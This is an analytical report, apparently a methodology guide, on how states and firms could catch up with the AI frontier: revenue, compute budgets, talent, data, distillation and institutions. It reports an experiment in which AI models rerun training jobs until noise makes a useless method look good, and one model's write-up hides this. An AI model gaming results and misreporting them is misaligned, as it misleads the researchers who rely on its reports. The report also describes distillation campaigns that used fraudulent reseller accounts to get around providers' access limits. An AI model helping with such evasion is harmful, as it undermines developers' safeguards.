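China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium's estimates for each firm, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), range from about $4 billion a year at ByteDance to $0.5 billion at DeepSeek. If the Chinese firms also had a tenth of the two US firms' compute, and the US total grew three- to fourfold a year, the simple lag formula would put the Chinese firms 20 to 25 months behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models.

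This is partly because China trails the United States by less in investment than in revenue. Rhodium estimates that China will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. A firm with few customers can also devote more of its chips to research. DeepSeek uses over 70 per cent of its computing power for training, according to Zhang's *Do China's "six AI dragons" earn only 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue?*, an account of Epoch AI's research on the Chinese firms. OpenAI devotes about half of its computing power to R&D.

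Open weights also hold down revenue without making the models worse. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash the same day it put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose which company runs a model for them. Within three weeks, 26 other companies were offering the model, some at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent, even though use of the model grew. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

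Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July alarmed investors because, according to Fortune (2026), it challenged the idea that American firms could keep a sizable lead by outspending their rivals. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. An analyst who used revenue to judge who could build a strong model would have left out Moonshot, which earns about $1 billion a year.

Revenue is a better guide to who can keep going. The Chinese labs also keep less of each dollar they earn. According to Ifeng, Rhodium puts gross margins in 2026 at about 26 per cent for Z.ai and 18 per cent for MiniMax, against 65 per cent for Anthropic. The Chinese labs therefore need new money from shareholders to grow, and Rhodium thinks their further expansion will probably depend on the stock market.

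### Announced budgets

Most governments' AI budgets are small by comparison. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees, then worth about $1.25 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission, which covers computing power, datasets, start-ups and skills training over five years. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two weeks. India's whole budget would pay for a final training run the size of Grok 4's only at favourable prices, and would leave nothing for the experiments before it.

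France's headline number is far larger. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment, but most of it was private money, including pledges from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield and from the United Arab Emirates, and most of it was for data centres. The investors will want paying tenants, who may well be American. An analyst estimating what the French state or Mistral could spend on a model should count very little of the €109 billion.

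Even firm commitments take years to become spending. The lenders behind Anthropic's chips release their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Most of that commitment provided no computing power in 2026.

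A firm with enough money may also be unable to buy the chips it needs. Tencent had the cash to spend more, but its capital spending fell during 2025, which Rhodium attributes to difficulty in obtaining AI chips while American export rules kept changing. For a state programme, payments already made are the strongest evidence, followed by signed contracts with delivery dates. A budget line that names neither a supplier nor a year shows only intent.

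## Assess talent and know-how

A state or firm that has bought its chips still needs people who can keep thousands of them working on one job for months. If SK Telecom's engineers had not found the network problem that slowed A.X K1's training at the start, the run would have taken about three times as long.

Epoch AI divides a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training jobs and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. A newcomer can read about some of this in published work. The Abu Dhabi team published the data, code and training logs of its K2-Horizon models, and DeepSeek has described its methods in seven main papers.

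Other knowledge moves with people. Leading companies publish little about what they tried and abandoned, or about which ideas work in a small test but fail in a large run. Someone who has worked at one for two years knows much of this, and Pilz and colleagues list job changes among the main ways the leaders' methods now spread.

The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. An experienced engineer can often tell that a training run is going wrong before the test scores drop, and judge whether to stop it. The two pilots in *No Second Run* gave a new team some of this experience at modest cost. It's hard to say how much know-how falls into each category, but an old experiment in bomb design suggests how far the published part can take a beginner.

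### Designing a bomb and building one

In May 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. D. A. Dobson and D. N. Pipkorn worked on it part-time, and R. W. Selden later replaced Pipkorn. Livermore staff stood in for the technicians a real country would have had, so the physicists described the tests they wanted in writing and a committee wrote back with results.

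They chose the harder of the two known designs, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, and finished it in December 1966 after about three person-years of work. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew that a bomb could work, and they had two decades of open publications on shock waves, explosives and reactors.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) separates two problems for a country that wants a small stockpile: making the material and designing the weapon. The experiment covered only the design, and it is unclear whether the design would have worked because the government still withholds much of the report. The designers, Dobson and Selden, were confident in it. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked it with the laboratory's own computer codes, got different figures, and thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.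 The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who finds no sign in the report that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. Wellerstein also stresses the gap between designing a weapon on paper and building one.

The designers also misjudged their own progress. In late 1965 they thought they were a month or two from a final design, but they needed another year. They hadn't realised that the remaining calculations would change their whole understanding of the problem. An inexperienced AI team's forecast of its own schedule deserves similar suspicion.

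In AI, the design is the architecture, the training recipe and the code, and building means carrying out the recipe on thousands of chips. Practice is easier with AI than with bombs, since a team can train and test a small model overnight, whereas every bomb test uses up scarce plutonium. But some faults appear only at full size, when a second attempt costs millions of dollars and takes several months. A state that has only good graduates and technical reports is therefore in about the same position as Dobson and Selden in 1966, who had designed a bomb but not built one.

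### How many people it takes

Strong models have come from fairly small organisations. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4. According to their Hong Kong listing documents, MiniMax had about 385 in September 2025 and Z.ai about 880 in June 2025, with roughly three-quarters of them in research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic now employ thousands, but many of them sell and support products.

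In June 2026, Stanford's Hoover Institution counted 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers. Only 31 of them, whom it calls the Key Team, appear on all seven. This suggests that a company can keep close to the frontier with a few dozen people who stay for years and a few hundred around them. The count is only a rough guide to staffing, since some authors may have been interns or may have left, and engineers who ran the data centre may not be listed. DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier in CAISI's tests, so a company that wants to lead probably needs more people.

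### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the publications and affiliations of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. They could establish histories for 201, more than half of whom had never left China for study or work. Only 49 had ever held an American research position, and 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the United States.

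The Hoover Institution's 2026 update added two more papers and found much the same. Of 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them returned too, so a long stay did not make people noticeably more likely to settle there.

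An opinion piece in The Stanford Review argues that America trained its own competitors, because researchers with American doctorates went home "bringing the tacit art of doing research with them". Part of the evidence fits this. The 80 DeepSeek researchers with any American affiliation are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 Key Team members have purely Chinese careers, a smaller share than in the full pool, though some of the other 21 may just have incomplete records. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered more at the core of the company than in the wider team. But that experience is now in China, and changing American visa rules would not remove it.

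The citation figures are weaker evidence of prior talent. The median citation count for the full pool rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because so many people cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. An analyst who used citations to predict which teams will do well would partly be measuring the teams' past success.

China's experience probably doesn't carry over to most other countries. China has large universities and several companies that train large models, so graduates can gain experience at one company and take it to another. In a country with excellent universities but no such company, graduates learn the research from papers and then go abroad to get practical experience.

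### What Meta's money bought

Meta tried to buy experience. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, although it owned more AI chips than almost anyone. In June it paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Meta then hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Some offers reportedly exceeded $100 million.

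The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. The model was close to the leaders on general tests, but by December only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models within eight points of the record on Epoch AI's index. Hiring a team seems to have brought a company that had fallen behind most of the way back in under a year.

It's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new people, because the laboratory's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025 and Meta kept engineers who had trained the earlier Llama models. But Llama 4 shows that a company can have the chips and the money and still fall behind, so the likelier constraint at that point was Meta's people or the way it organised them.

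Even at these salaries, researchers would cost less than compute. A hundred researchers paid $10 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, compared with $3 billion to $14 billion of R&D compute for a programme that ends in a training run the size of Grok 4's. A rich state could afford the salaries but would have more trouble persuading people to move, since most of Meta's recruits already lived near its offices and could expect more computing power at Meta than almost anywhere else.

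### Whether AI agents ease the gate

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, now do some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure was 23 per cent in March, and that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

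The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Their success at monitoring matters for latecomers, because watching a run and spotting trouble is one of the skills they lack. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall this year, and one stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements.

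In one test, AI models did much worse than human researchers at inventing a training method. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to develop a new post-training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that trains a model to learn from its own mistakes and that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

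A latecomer mostly needs to reproduce methods, so it may care less about invention. But the models also struggled with reproduction. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not fully match the human method, although it was probably in their training data, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. The gap between published and tacit knowledge affects AI models too.

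Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical training jobs until random variation made a useless method look good, and Sol's write-up didn't mention this. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar problem in two case studies where agents took on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. A team without experienced people may not notice when a result is wrong, so for now agents probably add more to a team with some experts than to one with none.

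That may change soon. When OpenAI asked its researchers about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said its Codex agent helped produce key pre-training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, which tests AI models, measured improvement on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic at 1.9 times the historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that the assessment was not a controlled experiment and that gains on such tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

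### From a shortage of people to a shortage of chips

Researchers who use AI agents need chips to run them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to $600,000 per researcher. A team of 300 would spend $180 million, close to the $216 million that Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

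The number of chips needed is still moderate. If OpenAI's margin is about the same as Anthropic's 65 per cent, $840 of the $2,400 pays for computing. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that buys each researcher 280 to 560 chip-hours a day, or 12 to 23 H100s running round the clock. The team of 300 would need 3,500 to 7,000 chips, compared with at least 210,000 for a programme that ends in a run the size of Grok 4's.

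But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on agents has recently been doubling about every month. Five more doublings would have the same team using 110,000 to 220,000 chips, as many as some estimates for the rest of the programme. Growth at that pace can't last long, and cheaper models will offset part of it. Still, an actor that replaced missing researchers with agents would need more compute, which is often the hardest input to get. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

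Using AI agents can also make an actor depend on a foreign supplier for its talent. A European programme that relied on Claude to monitor its training runs would have lost access to its best models in June 2026, when Anthropic switched them off. Downloaded open-weight models are less exposed to this risk, but they are also less capable.

### Estimating the team

To estimate how many experienced people an actor could assemble in a year, an analyst should count those who have done the work recently. One workable test is whether someone has helped with a large pre-training run or the post-training of a strong model in the past three years. The author lists of technical reports are a good place to start, and public job histories show where those people went next. This count will miss engineers who don't publish and most staff of closed companies.

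The number available within a year is roughly

E = sN + r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + …

where N is the number of experienced people the actor already employs and s is the share who will stay. Each P is a pool of people elsewhere, such as citizens working at foreign developers, and r is the share of that pool who would arrive within the year.

A hypothetical country has 25 experienced people and keeps 80 per cent of them. It persuades 10 per cent of its 120 citizens at leading developers abroad to come home, and recruits 3 per cent of a pool of 300 foreigners. That gives it 20 + 12 + 9 = 41 people, somewhat more than DeepSeek's Key Team. If nobody came from abroad, it would have 20.

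The arrival rates are the least certain part of this. The Hoover figure of 70.3 per cent describes where people ended up over whole careers, so it would greatly overstate what a recruitment drive could achieve in a year. Meta's dozens of hires are probably near the upper limit for one company, even with a very large budget. Whole teams sometimes move together, which is quicker. In November 2023, within days of OpenAI's board dismissing the chief executive, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to take them.

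The analyst should count people by skill as well as in total, and treat the scarcest skill as the limit, because forty specialists in post-training can't make up for having no one who has run a cluster of 10,000 chips. AI agents can fill some of the gaps in monitoring and troubleshooting, but the analyst shouldn't yet count on them to decide which experiments to run or whether a result is real. If the agents come from a supplier that might refuse to provide them, the analyst should also make an estimate without them.

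## Check the data, and what can be copied from existing models

An experienced team with enough chips also needs training data. Some of it is free online, but some comes only from having millions of customers. A developer that is behind can make up for some of the data it lacks by copying from stronger models, so an analyst has to assess data and copying together.

### What each stage of training needs

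| Data | Where developers use it | How an entrant could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and public code | Pre-training | Free collections, or its own crawl of the web |
| Books, news archives and forum posts | Pre-training and mid-training | Licences from the owners |
| Tasks and answers written by experts | Post-training | Paying specialists, directly or through a data company |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Post-training | Buying or building them |
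| Records of what users ask and accept | Post-training, and choosing what to improve | A popular product |

A lack of public text keeps few states or firms from building frontier AI. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb, a free collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, about as much as the Abu Dhabi team used to pre-train its largest model. SK Telecom had enough compute to train A.X K2 on only about half the text it had.

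Larger runs need more text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A run takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the text it needs is

D = √(20C / 6)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP and D is the number of tokens. A pre-training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, and one ten times larger about 130 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

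The formula is only a rough guide. A.X K1 trained on about 300 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, so the real need may be several times higher than the formula gives. But leading developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which needs less text. Either way, a text shortage would affect the leaders before it affected a follower with less compute. A latecomer aiming straight for the frontier would have to collect far more text than the free collections contain.

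Licensed material is cheap compared with chips. When the discussion site Reddit went public in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Expert-written tasks are affordable too. If 20,000 tasks each took a specialist five hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $10 million.

Reinforcement-learning environments cost more. An environment is a task together with the software the model acts in and the grader that scores it. For example, the model might have to process a refund in a copy of an online shop. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is nearly three times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in a year. A developer that buys environments still needs someone on its team who can judge whether the graders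 are any good.

User records are the one kind of data that an entrant can't simply buy. A developer can learn from them what people want done, where the model fails and which answers people keep. American and Chinese firms both have many users. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June. A state laboratory with no product has no user records. A firm that releases its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 Flash, gives up some of this data to the other companies that then serve many of its users.

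Still, user records don't seem to decide who has the best models. ByteDance earns several times as much from AI as Moonshot and presumably has many more users, but several smaller Chinese rivals have overtaken its models, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has accused those rivals of copying from Claude, while ByteDance's founder had reportedly forbidden its researchers to train on rivals' outputs. This is weak evidence, since ByteDance is only one company and may have fallen behind for other reasons, but it suggests that copying can help a developer more than a large user base.

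Governments have shown little interest in data. Data projects made up only 5 per cent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Court records or text in a small language can make a model more useful at home, but they would hardly raise its score on a general index. A lack of data alone is therefore unlikely to stop a state or firm from building frontier AI, though the need for data adds to the cost and favours firms with products.

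### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer picks a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it. The developer sends the prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers, often using automatic tests or another model, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest. It tests the student and writes more prompts for whatever the student still does badly.

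The training step works like pre-training. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log q(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer and q(yₜ) is the probability the student gave it. A company that distils its own model has more to work with, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. If the teacher gave 60 per cent to one word and 30 per cent to a synonym, the company can train the student to match both numbers. An outsider sees only the word that came out.

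Copying from an existing model can take a fairly small number of examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

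Two experiments show what distillation transfers. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. On tests of facts, coding and reasoning they had barely improved, except on tasks that the training examples covered. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a much stronger Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics but scored 60 per cent on doctoral-level science questions, against o1-preview's 73.

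Distillation probably teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. Qwen had learned plenty of mathematics in pre-training, and 1,000 examples taught it to work through a problem at length, but they could not supply the scientific knowledge it lacked. A follower therefore needs a good base model to gain much from copying. The teacher model's answers also don't contain the leader's code, its failed experiments or its methods for keeping a large run going. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the student model is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards against misuse.

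A student model can surpass its teacher at particular tasks if the developer adds reinforcement learning, because a grader rewards any solution that works, including ones the teacher would not have found. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than imitation.

### What Anthropic and others disclosed

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It has accused four Chinese companies of getting access through fraudulent accounts to train their own models.

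| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million (may include the earlier ones) | September 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The companies in the February disclosure bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the Moonshot accounts by matching technical records to the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, to provide scores for reinforcement learning. They also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

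Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

By a rough calculation, this was cheap. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 13 million exchanges would yield 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output, those tokens would cost about $390,000, plus the cost of the prompts. Even ten times that would be under 3 per cent of MiniMax's annual spending on R&D compute. Training a model like A.X K1 once on all 26 billion tokens would take about 1/400 of the compute used to pre-train it.

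Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. Chips matter more for building the base model and for reinforcement learning on the copied tasks than for training on the answers. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its counts of exchanges don't measure how much the student models improved.

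OpenAI and three American agencies have made similar claims. Mahmood, a witness before the House of Representatives committee on China, quoted a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and dated the activity to "at least late 2024", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

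The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters reported the June accusation in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered its questions in November. The Chinese government rejected the agencies' claims. In talks in July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls.

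### Limits on using a model's outputs

Developers first tried to limit copying through their terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported in November that both had tightened these limits. These terms do little against a company that uses false accounts, and distillation is not illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that American export controls did not cover it. In July the US Treasury secretary threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions and blacklisting.

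Technical defences may do more to limit distillation. Anthropic uses software to look for signs of it, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. It has tightened checks on the types of account that resellers most often abuse, including education and start-up accounts. It also shares information with other labs and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

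These defences seem to be having some effect. People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The model was due in November, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that it may not appear until 2027. A new American rule on overseas computing power could delay it further, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably didn't cause the original delay.

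Moonshot responded by copying from other American companies. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person who said the latest Google and Meta releases had become attractive substitutes. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore help only to the extent that other strong models are also hard to copy. Z.ai turned to a different design, releasing GLM-5.4 on an existing base of 750 billion parameters. The company says the model performs as well as models three to four times that size.

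### Level with the leader, or close behind

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot and ByteDance's record support this view. Tighter safeguards would not have slowed anyone down if copying made little difference.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese companies have published methods that outsiders can check and use, which gives this some support. Denain and Wu mention a finding that GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which might suggest that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers. They give it little weight because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model could pick up the name there.

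Neither side has evidence that distillation alone can let a follower catch up with the leader. The follower can't start until the leader releases a model, and it then has to collect answers, train on them and test the result. MiniMax needed a day to switch teachers, and the Abu Dhabi team's post-training took 13 days of running time. A follower that already has a strong base model might therefore finish in one to three months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure when it came out, which is within that range. By then the leader is working on its next model, and it may already have a better one that it hasn't released.

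A follower can match the leader on a single skill, as Kimi K3 did in Arena's front-end coding tests. It could match the leader overall only if the leader slowed down or the follower added something of its own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that distilled models only appear to match American ones. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he thinks their abilities may not hold up as defences against distillation improve.

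An analyst should treat copying as an input that someone else supplies, here unwillingly, and estimate a follower's lag with and without it. Copying only partly explains why Z.ai's measured lag of about six months is so far below the 17 or more months that the simple compute formula gives, so its lag without copying would probably fall between the two. A CNBC report that Tao cites suggests that the gap could widen through 2027. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the new limits on computing power or the stronger safeguards widened it, because they arrived at almost the same time.

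### Starting from an open-weight model

A government or company that can't distil from Claude or GPT without breaking the terms of service can use open-weight models instead. For example, DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model explicitly allows distillation. The distiller can also see an open-weight model's output probabilities, which providers of closed models usually withhold, and the publisher can't cut off access once the weights are downloaded.

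Open weights also let an actor skip pre-training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold the model, though serving many users takes far more. Anyone who stole a leading developer's weights would likewise need only the compute to run the model.

The best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average this year, so almost any state can have a model nearly as good as the leaders'. Most national model projects start from an open-weight model. Fine-tuning adapts it to a language, a style or a specialised job for a small fraction of the original cost. It does little to improve general ability, for the same reason that 1,000 examples could not add to s1's knowledge of science.

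More ambitious post-training can improve a model much further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better than its predecessor without changing the base model, and a newcomer could in principle do the same with another developer's base model. But it would need reinforcement learning environments, many chips and people who know how to run reinforcement learning at scale, which is most of what a frontier developer needs. It would also lack the original training data, which few companies publish, so it could not easily find out what the model had learned or why it fails.

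Fine-tuning also doesn't teach a team to pre-train. A country that has adapted foreign models for three years may have good engineers, but none of them will have kept a large pre-training run going. If the publishers stop releasing weights, the country can still use the last models it downloaded, but it will fall behind the frontier. To build a replacement, it would need the chips and experienced people it had avoided paying for.

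## Judge the institutions: can the actor turn its inputs into a model?

An actor that has chips, money, experienced people and data still needs an organisation that can put them to work on one model. For example, several countries bought most of what they needed to build nuclear weapons and still failed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans tried to explain such failures in his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). According to *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay he adapted from it, all seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had a bomb by 2012, and they took about 17 years, even though far more of the science was public by then.

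### Interference and neglect

Hymans blames poor management when weapons projects fail. Scientists do well when they have ample resources, control how they do their own work and feel committed to the goal, often out of national pride. States with a professional civil service usually allow these conditions. Where power depends on personal ties to the ruler, politicians tend to meddle in technical decisions and staff learn to avoid blame.

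In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel, who gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years and produced no weapons-grade uranium. China was much poorer in the early 1960s, but General Nie Rongzhen protected its nuclear scientists from political interference, and it tested a bomb in 1964. China's programme deteriorated soon afterwards, when Mao's Cultural Revolution put politics ahead of science.

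Foreign help does not make up for bad management. Libya bought everything in A.Q. Khan's catalogue of nuclear equipment, but after it gave up its weapons program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

Several reviewers admired the book but doubted parts of its explanation. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), an exchange with Hymans, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the quality of a state's institutions does not match the efficiency of its programme very well. The Soviet Union ran the second most efficient programme ever. The United States ran the most efficient one, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Fuhrmann also thinks the Second World War contributed a lot to the speed of the American programme.

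Gaurav Kampani objects that Saddam mostly left the nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, insisted on an unproven enrichment technique and restricted what colleagues could tell one another. Iraq was also short of trained staff and industry. Hymans's theory does not easily explain why the same regime succeeded with chemical weapons and missiles.

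Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes nearly the opposite problem, neglect. Both rulers had weakened their own states to stay in power, so they had no reliable way to find out how the work was going. Libyan scientists often didn't turn up, and sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor. In 1985 Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, and in 1987 nobody would admit that they were going to miss the date. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, but Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within.

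North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, a 2012 interview in The Diplomat, he said the country had shown only a bare minimum of explosive capacity after 30 to 50 years of trying. Five years later it tested a device of well over 100 kilotons. *Explaining North Korea's Unlikely Success*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, offers one explanation, that a ruler with a weak state but no serious rivals at home has a better chance of success than one who is fighting off challengers.

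Hymans does not claim that bad institutions make success impossible, and accepts in the reply to the reviewers that "institutions are not destiny". For AI, this suggests that an analyst should treat bad institutions as a reason to expect an actor to take longer, not as a reason to rule it out. The delay matters more in AI, though, because the frontier keeps moving.

### What to ask of a state

An analyst should find out who makes the technical decisions in a state's AI programme and whether a minister can overrule them partway through. A pre-training run lasts months, and a new demand in the second month could mean starting again. The state also needs someone who can judge the work and will report bad news. Judging the work should be easier in AI than it was in Iraq, because outsiders can test a finished model, whereas Saddam had to take his scientists' word.

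How quickly the state releases money also matters. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a chip order that waits a year for approval will supply only a fifth as large a share of a frontier run's computing power. Permits and grid connections can take even longer, as the waits around Dublin and in Northern Virginia suggest, but a state that rents its chips avoids those delays.

Governments also tend to spread money across regions and universities. That may be good research policy, but it splits up the chips that one large training run needs.

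An actor also needs an organisation that can train the model. Britain had a suitable lab in DeepMind, which Google bought for around $500 million in 2014, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. DeepMind is still based in London, but it is now part of Google.

### What to ask of a firm

Firms can divide their chips too. Until April 2023 Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, each with its own models. Google merged them, and the combined lab announced its first Gemini model that December.

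Stable leadership matters because staff can leave. OpenAI came close to losing most of its employees in November 2023 and kept them by reinstating the chief executive within days.

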